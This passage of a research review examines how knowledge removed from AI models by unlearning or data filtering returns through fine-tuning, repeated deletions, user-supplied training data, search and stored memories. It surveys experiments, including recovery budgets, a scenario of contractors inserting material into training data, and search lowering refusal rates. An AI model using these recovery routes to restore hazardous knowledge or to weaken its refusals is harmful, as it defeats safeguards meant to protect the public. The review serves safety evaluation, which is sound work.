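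One proposed explanation is that gradient-based unlearning makes each token of a text less probable but leaves the associations between tokens in place. When later training makes the first part of an association probable again, the second part becomes more probable too.

### Shared topic or shared sentence form

If associations cause the recovery, new data more closely related to the removed material should restore it more often. Hu and colleagues found some support for this in the experiment with names. Lists ending in "Anthony" restored the pair every time, lists of English women's names did so in 20% of tests, and gibberish in 9%.

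*BLUR* (2025), a benchmark by several of the same researchers, tested this on more realistic material. The researchers argued that earlier benchmarks made unlearning look easy because their questions about removed and retained knowledge were too different from each other. For relearning, they sorted harmless texts into three groups by how close their topic was to the removed knowledge. In the Harry Potter test, the closest group described Harry Potter, the middle group was about wizards and magic, and the most distant was "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin placeholder text. Recovery was strongest with the closest group and weakest with the placeholder text, so the researchers concluded that topic was the main factor.

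Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that sentence form matters more than topic. They worked mainly with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors. They started with a Llama 2 model that had learned all of them and made it unlearn ten authors. They tested whether the model could still give the full name of one of the ten when asked, for example, who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then compared further training on two sets of questions. One set had other questions about the same ten authors, such as what genre they wrote in. The other had questions worded like the test questions, asking for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember.

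The researchers measured how alike two sentences are in form by counting the fewest single-character edits that turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "born in Rome" and "born in Lima" are 12 characters long and differ by three edits, so their similarity is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. The name questions about other authors averaged a similarity of 0.45 to the removed questions, and the other questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

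In one series of runs, training on questions about the same authors brought back no names in 47 steps, even though many of the answers included those names, often next to the author's birthplace. Training on the name questions about other authors brought back 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. There were only ten authors, so each name accounts for about ten percentage points. Yoon and colleagues also ran both kinds of training on a never-trained control, which gave none of the names at any point.

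The name questions about other authors came from the retain set. This suggests that a developer who replays old data to keep a model from forgetting could restore removed answers even after filtering out every removed document, if the replayed sample contains enough text of the same form. Yoon and colleagues did not test replay itself, and a replayed sample would normally be far more varied than their name questions.

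Yoon and colleagues also reran the BLUR comparison. BLUR had measured recovery after one pass through each of the three groups of text, so the larger groups had received more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. They gave all groups the same number of steps and took the highest score reached during training. Most of the advantage of the text closest in topic then disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even the Latin filler restored about as much as the text about Harry Potter.

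This result is evidence against topic as the main cause of the recovery, but it does not support sentence form very well. Yoon and colleagues point out that the filler had a similarity of 0.182 to the removed text, against 0.189 for the descriptions of Harry Potter, so their account predicts similar recovery. But both scores are low, and a page of Latin does not, in any ordinary sense, share the sentence form of an English trivia question. A simpler explanation is that this particular unlearning was so fragile that almost any further training disturbed it. This is plausible given Zheng and colleagues' experiment on spurious forgetting, in which 150 training steps hid knowledge that a little more training restored.

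Experiments in which Yoon and colleagues varied sentence form directly give better evidence for its role. They chose ten "What is..." questions about Harry Potter and made the model unlearn the material. Training it on text that answered five of the questions then had little effect, while training it on questions in the same form about Sherlock Holmes, *Star Wars* and other fictional worlds restored much of the lost ability. In a third test, they made the model unlearn a biochemistry passage, then trained it on the passage's sentences with the key terms replaced by unrelated words, such as "kayaks" for a type of cell. After about 24 steps, the model answered nearly as well as before the unlearning. This test separates form from topic less cleanly, because the altered sentences still named the enzyme that the passage was about.

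Yoon and colleagues also offer an explanation for why form would matter. Answers in TOFU begin with similar phrases, such as "The full name of the author is". Because these phrases recur in so many examples, unlearning mostly suppresses them and affects the name itself less. When the researchers supplied the opening phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names makes the opening phrase probable again, and the name then follows. Hu and colleagues found something similar with "Anthony" and "Mark", where the first name played the role that the opening phrase plays here.

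To prevent this recovery, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning, so that no single wording dominated. This lowered the set's similarity to the name questions about other authors from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning on the paraphrases, neither training on those name questions nor supplying the opening phrase brought the removed knowledge back. The model also retained more of what it was meant to keep, averaging 0.31 on the retain set instead of 0.16, although both scores are low. Paraphrases written by a small open-weight model worked nearly as well as GPT-4o's. The test somewhat favours this method because it mainly checks for recovery through the sentence form that the paraphrasing was designed to break up.

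Neither explanation covers all the results. The character descriptions that brought back passages of a Harry Potter novel read like an encyclopedia and do not obviously share a sentence form with the novel. The partial effect of women's names in the experiment with name lists, which Hu and colleagues attribute to relatedness, could equally come from the shared format of a list of English names. In the two-weight example, only the overlap between the new training step and the direction that restores the removed answer mattered. Either a shared topic or a shared form can produce this overlap. Yoon and colleagues measured it directly for their two training sets and found that the gradients from the name questions were much closer to those from the removed questions than those from the other set were.

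### Image generators

The effect also occurs in image models. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) studied Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text. Developers use unlearning to stop such models from drawing particular people, copyrighted characters or violent scenes. The researchers applied seven unlearning methods and then fine-tuned each model on randomly chosen images of the same general kind, excluding whatever they had removed. For example, after removing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the removed person or object.

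| Method | Celebrities, after unlearning | Celebrities, after fine-tuning | Objects, after unlearning | Objects, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

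Photographs of other people cannot teach a model what Jennifer Aniston looks like, so the celebrity results are convincing even without a control model that was never trained on the removed celebrities. They also resemble accidental recovery more closely than most of the language experiments do, because the researchers did not choose the images for their effect. Some cases took very little training. In a version with ten removed celebrities, 20 steps were enough to start undoing MACE.

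UCE is the clearest case in which almost nothing returned. Most of the other methods adjust the model by gradient steps, but UCE calculates a direct change to the weights that connect words to the picture, so that a celebrity's name leads to the same result as a general phrase such as "a person". Suriyakumar and colleagues think this makes the change harder to disturb, at least for concepts tied to a particular word. UCE worked much less well for violent and hateful images, which have no single name. The rate for these images was 64.9% after unlearning and rose only to 67.0% after fine-tuning, because UCE had removed little to begin with. With UCE and three other methods, a model asked for a permitted object, such as an aeroplane, also sometimes drew a removed one, such as a car.

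Suriyakumar and colleagues also proved a result about a linear version of such a model. Call the erased directions C and the directions of the new gradients S, and assume that unlearning was perfect, so that the weights have no component in C. Then the part of the new gradient that falls in C has a size of at least

2 √(1 − α) √γ,

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as more noise is mixed into the training image, and γ measures the overlap between S and C. Another bound shows that even a small gradient can produce a large change in directions where the training images vary little. This is the two-weight example in a more general form, and it has the same limitation. It starts from weights that hold nothing in the erased directions, so it would apply equally to a never-trained control with those weights. It explains how fine-tuning can disturb an erased concept, but not how the model recovers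 a particular face. In addition, γ is a worst-case measure. It falls to zero if even one of the new directions misses C entirely, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

### Deletions that undo earlier deletions

Unlearning is a form of training, so carrying out a second deletion request can disturb the result of the first. This matters most in privacy work, where requests arrive over years, but a developer who removes newly discovered hazards one at a time would face the same problem.

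Park, Shin and Woo (2026), in *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal*, removed three classes of images from a classifier, then another three, then three more. With SalUn, one of the methods in the table above, accuracy on the first three classes rose from 1.33% just after their removal to 16.11% after the second round. On a set of faces, it rose from 0.67% to 37.75%. Controls retrained without the removed classes stayed at 0% throughout. On the first set of images, accuracy rose from 16.33% to 68.78% with simple gradient ascent, but only from 1.33% to 2.00% with a method called SCRUB. With the researchers' own method, which trains the model to rank a removed class below the remaining ones, accuracy stayed at zero on both sets.

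Another test in the same study shows how much the control matters. The model guessed people's age group, and the researchers removed individual people from the training data. With their own method, accuracy on people removed earlier reached 78.65% after three rounds. A control that had never trained on those people scored 66.80%, because a model can often estimate the age group of someone it hasn't seen. At most, the difference of about 12 points could be a sign of remaining knowledge, although the 78.65% alone would look like a complete failure.

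Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning*, studied much longer series of deletions. When they used SalUn to remove one class of images at a time, the model at first forgot the classes removed in rounds 35 to 60 well, but it later recognised most of them again. With other methods, each new deletion worked less well than the last.

The explanation again uses a linear model, in which successive deletions push the weights along a shared direction and each gradient-ascent step multiplies the weights' component in that direction by 1 + ρ. After n deletions the component has grown by a factor of at least (1 + ρ)ⁿ, which is about 19 for ρ = 0.05 and 60 deletions. The model would stop working if this growth continued, so something must limit it. Later updates may avoid the shared direction, which weakens new deletions, or push against it, which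 partly undoes old ones. In the runs with SalUn, the updates around the affected rounds swung back and forth along the main shared direction, as expected under this explanation. However, the mathematics shows that something must cancel the growth without showing that this brings old classes back, and the detailed record of which classes returned comes from a single run.

Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CATA*, found a milder version in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They calculated a separate change to the weights for each of five deletions and, after each deletion, applied the average of the changes so far to the original model. Accuracy on the first deleted class fell from 64% to 0%, stayed there for two more rounds, and then rose to 4% and 16%. The researchers attribute the recovery to changes that point in opposite directions and cancel out. Dilution may also contribute,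 because each change counts for only a fifth of an average of five. Discarding the conflicting parts before averaging kept accuracy on the first class at 0%.

With another method in their comparison, the model probably broke down and gave the same label to almost any picture. Its accuracy on the first class rose from 0% to 74%, but by then it was right on only 0.01% of the images from the classes it was meant to keep. The rise therefore probably doesn't show that removed knowledge returned.

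### From short experiments to models in use

The language models in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights, and the studies of repeated deletion used image classifiers and CLIP. Much larger models might store knowledge more redundantly, which would make it harder to remove and easier to bring back, but none of these studies tested that.

The training was also short and unusually uniform. Yoon and colleagues' name questions all had one form, and the longest run was 47 steps. A company's own files would mix many forms and subjects, so training on them could push the model much less toward any particular removed answer. Longer training also does not necessarily bring back more. In a TOFU test by Hu and colleagues, which tried to recover book titles absent from the new data, the success rate was above 70% after brief unlearning. It was lower after longer unlearning, and it also fell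 when the later training continued past about 40 steps. Because recovery can peak and then fall, the published figures are hard to apply to a product. Yoon and colleagues' reanalysis of BLUR and Deeb and Roger's recovery rates both use the best result the researchers found, whereas a developer updating a model for other reasons would stop at an arbitrary point, probably with less recovery.

None of the experiments used live feedback like the kind Cursor collects, or followed a language model through months of updates. The random celebrity pictures are the closest to ordinary customer data, but they come from image generation, where the removed item is a face rather than a long technical procedure. A model that recovers short items such as dates, names and labels might still be unable to give someone usable instructions.

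Even a modest risk is a problem for a company that sells fine-tuning, because the company can't easily screen for it. Yoon and colleagues note that a provider could reject training files about a removed subject, but files that only share sentence patterns with the removed material would look harmless, and rejecting them would turn away ordinary customers. The provider would have to test the model again after the customer's training, using questions about removed material that the customer's files never mention.

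## Learning the removed material again from new data

A model that truly lacks a piece of knowledge can still learn it from new data that contain or imply it, which is called reacquisition. The model has no head start, so a control model never trained on the material would learn it just as fast from the same data.

No removal method can rule out a model relearning the removed material while it remains a general learner. Suppose a company trains its model on new immunology research to keep it up to date. The same training step would work equally well on a removed virology paper, because the loss doesn't depend on whether someone decided to remove that material. A developer can screen the new data or add a penalty to the training, but these are separate safeguards that have to keep working for as long as the model keeps learning. The original removal only increases the amount of relevant text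 the model needs to learn the material, so how long it protects a product depends on how fast such text arrives.

### Training a filtered model on what the filter removed

Data filtering offers the cleanest test of how hard it is to relearn removed material, because a model trained on filtered data has never seen that material, apart from whatever the filter missed, and so serves as a control. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how they filtered that text.

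The filter worked in two stages, first a word list and then a small classifier. To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on hazardous biology. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary on EleutherAI's blog, reports that the list had about 6,000 terms and that over 400 million documents were screened. Around 90% of the documents contained fewer than two listed terms and passed. The rest went to the classifier, which was trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list caught, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in the final stage. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

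Choosing the longest of the four answers to each WMDP biology question gives 46% accuracy, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test in which the model judged how probable each answer was without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on the second test and showed no measurable loss of general knowledge.

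For comparison, the researchers took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a method that trains small added weights so that hazardous text produces internal representations at right angles to the original ones. Before any further training, this worked about as well as filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change because those models had never learned the hazardous material.

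The researchers then trained the models on the hazardous documents themselves, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The full run went through the collection twice, so only about half of those tokens were distinct text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the models with circuit breaking did. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same result less favourably, saying that the model takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the removed knowledge. They estimate that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing.

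O'Brien and colleagues say that the budget is not very large, since anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder. Building the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. Their expectation is reasonable for a model that someone downloads and attacks, but much weaker for a product that learns from its users, because they may supply the text for free.

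O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to teach. Training on these documents often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the test. A higher score after an update is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model has learned the dangerous facts.

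### What developers have published since

Developers have published little about how filtering holds up in their products. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, August 2025) reported Anthropic's experiments with filtering weapons-related text. Filtering lowered accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, filtering removed (33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25), or a third, of the model's above-chance accuracy. The paper left open how much of that third later fine-tuning would restore.

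Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents removed, the figure was about 1/30. These figures measure how little medicine the models learned in pretraining, not how hard it would be to teach them medicine afterwards.

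In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models showed a wider gap between the two on the removed subjects, such as virology and cybersecurity. The researchers mainly proposed storing each subject in a module that the developer can delete, which worked about as well as filtering. They tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect partial recovery with much more. Anthropic describes the same work in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* and says it has not used the method in its production models.

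Filtering has been found to work better in larger models, but a filtered model can still get better at the removed subject as it grows. Maiwald and colleagues saw both effects in models that learn from protein sequences. On one task with viral proteins, an ordinary model's score rose by 0.196 as it grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, while the score of a model trained without viral proteins rose by 0.071. The gap widened because the ordinary model improved faster.

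Little is public about commercial models. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI says that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "are incredibly secretive" about their pretraining. Companies also differ in what they mean by filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the removal of personal data and sexually explicit content, and leaves detectors for specific harms to future training runs. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien finds it hard to reconcile positive results from EleutherAI and Anthropic with negative ones from OpenAI, and wants research on how filtering changes with scale. In these works, the largest filtered language model that anyone reports trying to retrain is the one with 6.9 billion weights.

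### Why 300 million tokens is not a threshold

O'Brien and colleagues ended their experiment at 300 million tokens, but they found no evidence that a model suddenly learns the subject at that point. They note that tests like theirs can only set a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, since a different way of training might draw out worse behavior.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed the most medical fifth of a training collection, then counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A filtered model with about 1 billion weights needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book. A model a ninth as large needed 130,000, so model size made little difference. O'Brien and colleagues' budget is 3,000 times the 100,000 tokens that the larger model needed.

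Much of this difference probably comes from what each test measures. Predicting medical papers well depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly, while answering a hard virology question requires a particular fact. A filter that leaves many medical sentences in the training data also leaves the model less to relearn. The choice of test affects the comparison with unlearning too. By Rathi and Radford's measure, which is also based on predicting medical papers, a model with whole documents filtered out needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as one treated with the WMDP researchers' unlearning method. Removing single words and phrases raised that to 13 times. Together, these results make the large advantage for filtering in *Deep Ignorance* look less general, though neither contradicts the paper.

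Glarou and Jaggi also tried to make the removed material harder to relearn. After every 50 ordinary pretraining steps, they took one gradient-ascent step on some of the documents the filter had removed. The largest model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, some 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still a small amount of text.

The protein models needed far more data. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training the models on the withheld viral sequences. The largest model needed between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens, assuming the usual six operations per weight per token. Each token is a single amino acid, so this figure does not apply to chat models. The computing cost at most $79. Smaller models recovered sooner, partly because they had less to recover.

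### An estimate of exposure

How quickly a product reaches such amounts depends on how much user text goes into training and what share of it is relevant. If the model needs N relevant tokens, trains on D tokens a day, and a fraction f of them is relevant, then

days needed = N / (D × f).

Suppose a system trains on a billion user tokens a day. If one token in 10,000 is relevant, the system receives 100,000 relevant tokens a day and needs 3,000 days, or about eight years, to reach 300 million. If one in 100 is relevant, it needs 30 days.

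There is little public evidence on the true share. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic searched these conversations for harmful biology and flagged 1,197 as high risk, or about one in 111,000. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tested the model's safeguards. The remaining 62 were ordinary conversations, about one in two million of the total. These figures are only a rough indication, because contractors are not typical customers and "high risk" is a narrower category than "relevant".

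The table applies the formula to all three shares, assuming a billion tokens a day and conversations of equal length.

| Relevant tokens needed | One in 111,000 | One in 10,000 | One in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (medical papers, filtering alone) | 11 days | 1 day | 14 minutes |
| 2.1 million (medical papers, filtering and suppression) | 232 days | 21 days | 5 hours |
| 300 million (the *Deep Ignorance* budget) | 91 years | 8 years | 30 days |

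The estimates range from minutes to most of a century, and both inputs are uncertain. Any single number of days given for a real product therefore mostly reflects the assumptions behind it.

The formula also treats every relevant token as equally useful, which may not be true when those tokens are diluted. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), researchers mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When biographies made up less than a certain share of the data, a model memorized almost none of them, even after long training, but above that threshold it quickly memorized many more. So a model might learn much less from 300 million relevant tokens spread over eight years than from the same tokens in a month, especially since it would also be forgetting in between. However, the threshold is lower for larger models, and the experiments used models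 far smaller than today's leading ones, which might therefore learn from a share too low for the models tested.

The quality of the text matters at least as much. The tokens O'Brien and colleagues used came from scientific papers. In a chat about virology, perhaps half the tokens are the model's own replies, which count as relevant in the formula but teach the model nothing if it doesn't know the subject. But those papers covered a whole field, and someone planning harm may need only one method from it, which could fit in a few thousand tokens. Models sometimes learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

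### Facts scattered across harmless documents

The estimate counts only text recognisably about the removed subject, but a model may also work out a fact that no single document contains. The earlier example of Ruth, Dan and Ana showed this with two premises the model already knew. In continual learning, the premises can arrive months apart from unconnected sources.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested this directly. In one of its five tasks, the researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between known cities and an unnamed city with a code number. A distance of 340 km from London fits every point on a circle. Adding the distance from Berlin leaves at most two points, and the distance from Madrid identifies the right one. No training example contained the answer, but the model could name the city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it,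 without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-4 did better at such tasks than the older GPT-3.5, and sometimes the models could infer the answer after training on the examples but not when the same examples were in the prompt.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes a version closer to continual learning, in which the clues come at different times. Researchers first trained GPT-4o on descriptions of fictitious chatbots, with no sample conversations. When they later gave it replies typical of one of these chatbots, it could use facts from that training to identify which one had written them.

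*Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024), however, found that models were poor at combining facts they had learned in training, even when related facts appeared next to each other in the training text. The models made the same inference easily when the facts were in the prompt. This was a fair picture of models in 2024, but it is weak evidence about current ones, which are much stronger. The test also didn't let models recall the facts one at a time in writing before reasoning from them, as models now routinely do.

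Maiwald and colleagues found mixed evidence in protein models on whether permitted data can fill the gap left by filtering. They fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins, using only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral measurements, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. Some of the improvement probably reflects a general skill at predicting the effects of mutations, since the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, though by less. The unfiltered model was still 0.091 ahead afterwards. In other tests, models needed sequences from a virus family to do well on that family, and did not readily generalise from other families.

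A city's identity or a single score is also much simpler than a working laboratory procedure. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from innocuous data, how much data that would take, and how the answer changes with scale. Still, the city experiment already shows a problem with screening new training data. A filter that judges each document separately would approve all the distances, because each is harmless. To detect the inference, the developer would have to ask the updated model about Paris.

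### Who supplies the data

Relevant text is most likely to come from specialists doing ordinary work. A vaccine company that trained its own copy of a model on 20 million tokens a day, half of them relevant, would reach 300 million relevant tokens in 30 days, as fast as the billion-token service with one relevant token in 100. Its text would also be unusually good training data, because it would include experts' corrections of the model's mistakes. The company would already have in its files the kind of expensive collection that O'Brien and colleagues hoped an attacker would struggle to build.

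Relearning the removed material may not matter much if the knowledge stays in one company's copy of the model, whose users mostly know the material already. It matters more if the developer combines what the model learns from all its customers into one model for everyone. Data from a few laboratories could then give millions of other users the knowledge that a filter had kept from them.

Someone might also supply the text on purpose. At a billion tokens a day, a person who wanted to raise the relevant share by one in 10,000 would have to submit 100,000 tokens daily. That is a book a day, which is easy to produce with a language model but also fairly easy to notice. A person who wanted the knowledge only for private use would have little reason to do this, since anyone who has the text and can fine-tune could train an open-weight model on it for under $100. It makes more sense for someone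 who wants to spread the knowledge to other people or have a stronger closed model reason about it. Contractors may be better placed than customers to do this. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. The company was concerned about what that person could get from an unfiltered model, but where contractors' conversations are used for training, the same person could also add material to the training data.

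The model can also produce the data itself. Reinforcement learning alone finds missing facts slowly. If the model gives the right answer with probability p, the first reward takes 1/p attempts on average, or about a million attempts when p is one in a million. Tools remove this obstacle because a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. Once a web search or a laboratory instrument returns the fact, p may be close to 1. Each rewarded answer then makes the model slightly more likely to give the fact, perhaps eventually without the search.

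An agent that runs experiments may also find a result that nobody has written down. O'Brien and colleagues built their word list from existing papers on hazardous biology. Such a list will catch a new result only if the agent's notes use terms from those papers.

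## Retrieved documents and stored memories

In the experiments so far, training a model on removed material has taken at least a book's worth of text, and often far more. But if a system puts a page from the right document in the context window, the model can use the missing knowledge at once, with no change to its weights.

### One question, with and without the page

Suppose a developer has removed everything about "tarn glaze", an invented pottery glaze, from a model. A potter asks how long to fire a damp pot with walls 12 millimetres thick. The model can only guess, so a release test made up of such questions would indicate that the removal had worked.

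The developer then connects the model to a search tool. The model searches for "tarn glaze firing time", and the system adds the resulting page to the prompt along with the question. The page gives two rules: fire for 5 minutes per millimetre of wall, and add half again if the clay is damp. The model multiplies 12 by 5, adds half of 60, and answers 90 minutes. The rules came from the page, but the abilities to read them, notice that the pot was damp and do the arithmetic came from the weights, and the developer had no reason to remove those abilities.

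Let θ be the weights, x the question and M(x) the text that the system retrieves for it. The answer is then

y = f(θ, [x; M(x)]).

Training changes θ, while retrieval changes only M(x). A release test with M(x) empty therefore tests a different system from the product with search.

If the product also keeps notes, the model may write "tarn glaze: 5 min/mm, +50% if damp" at the end of the session. A week later, it can use the note to answer the same question without searching, even if the page is no longer online.

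### Why better unlearning does not help

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) makes the general argument that a user can reintroduce removed knowledge by describing it to the model. Its example is a model that builds concepts out of simpler facts: an animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Even if a developer removes the tiger concept perfectly, the model still has "cat", "big" and "striped", so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but would also make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

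Shumailov and colleagues use the term "ununlearning" for supplying a model, through its prompt, with knowledge it has lost or never had. A model that was never trained on tigers can still learn about them from the prompt. Perfect unlearning would only make a model equivalent to that one, so a better unlearning algorithm can't solve the problem. They conclude that developers also have to filter the model's inputs and outputs, although they expect such filters to be imperfect because whether a request is harmful often depends on its context.

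The paper presents an argument without experiments, and an obvious reply is that a user who can define a tiger already knows what one is. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search. If a tool can find harmful information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing when the answer is one line on one page, but less so when someone would have to read forty papers and adapt their methods to the equipment at hand, because the model can do much of that work.

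### How much the supplied text restores

O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which a language model had written from the abstracts of scientific papers. The models received only the question in the "closed-book" version. They did well on the "open-book" version, in which they also received the abstract containing the answer.

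This was an easy form of retrieval, since the researchers supplied exactly the right abstract and had designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them from it. The result shows that filtering leaves reading comprehension intact, even in fairly weak models. The researchers didn't test how well a filtered model could find the papers itself and combine their information.

In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test on a harmless subject. They chose 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's shortest-path method. To make a model unlearn an algorithm, they rewarded it for readable answers that did not reveal the algorithm. They then gave it programming problems with time limits that ruled out slower methods, and offered either no hint, a general hint or a step-by-step description in words. The table shows the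 average percentage of successful attempts.

| Unlearned model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1 | 38.8 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6 | 13.3 | 46.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2 | 40.5 | 73.2 |

Without a hint, all three models failed every attempt to recover any of nine of the 20 algorithms. With the full description, Gemma's success rate on one of the nine, Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, rose from zero to 88.3%. The general hints helped much less, so the benefit probably depends on how complete the retrieved text is. Even with a complete description, no model succeeded in more than 19% of attempts on Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that uses every connection in a network once.

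Some of these gains may come from reminding the models of algorithms still encoded in their weights. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that unlearned facts often came back under methods that supplied no new information, and that multi-step reasoning questions often recovered them more effectively than direct questions. To separate reminding from teaching, researchers would have to give the same hints to a control model that was never trained on the removed knowledge. The filtered models in the open-book test are close to such a control, so they must have learned most of what they used from the abstracts.

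There is less public evidence about real search tools and dangerous subjects. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improved scores on biology risk evaluations. The paper studies gpt-oss, whose pretraining data OpenAI had filtered, but it doesn't measure how much of the filter's effect browsing cancels.

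Search may also weaken refusals, normally the next safeguard. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave small chat models access to Wikipedia or the open web. On one set of harmful requests, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights refused 96% of the time on its own, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with web search. Instructions to consider safety raised the web search figure to 77%. A Llama model of the same size changed much less, refusing 98% of the time on its own, 86% with Wikipedia and 88% with web search. Refusals fell fairly consistently across the models, but the size of the drop varied too much to predict the effect on a current product.

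### Models that cannot use what they read

Some unlearning methods interfere with a model's use of knowledge in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models were less able to answer the biology questions correctly, even when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking acts on any hazardous text the model processes, including text in the prompt.

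Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, treat this as a defect. They had two models unlearn some of the fictitious authors in TOFU, then put the removed facts in the prompt and asked about them. All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using the facts. On the smaller model, three methods brought performance close to zero, and the other three reduced it by at least 15.5%. A model treated with the WMDP researchers' method repeated the syllable "den" when asked about an author whose details were in the prompt.

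They focus on harmless but protected material, such as a customer's own records, which a company may have to erase from the weights but should still be able to use when the customer supplies them. They added a term to the unlearning loss that keeps the model's answers close to the original model's whenever the fact is in the prompt. Average scores on questions with the fact in the prompt rose from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on one model and from 0.62 to 0.97 on the other. How much the models recalled without the fact in the prompt changed little.

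A developer can therefore choose, to some extent, whether an unlearned model can use removed material that appears in the text it is given. Blocking that use makes the model less useful to ordinary users. *RA$^2$* (2026) describes unlearned models that keep their scores on a general knowledge test but fail on similar harmless questions when the prompt also mentions something close to the removed subject. A hospital pharmacist, for example, might run into this problem often.

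The block is also easier to undo than the model's lack of knowledge. Even fine-tuning on harmless data undid circuit breaking, and none of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried worked against fine-tuning combined with the open-book test. In a model that keeps learning, the safeguard against using what it reads could therefore fail long before the model learns the missing facts.

### Notes that outlast the session

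A retrieved page normally leaves the context window when the task ends, but an agent can keep access to what it learned by writing notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay about how agents could learn on the job without weight updates, describes an agent that finishes each task by writing short memories, which stay in every later prompt, and longer documentation, which it can look up when needed.

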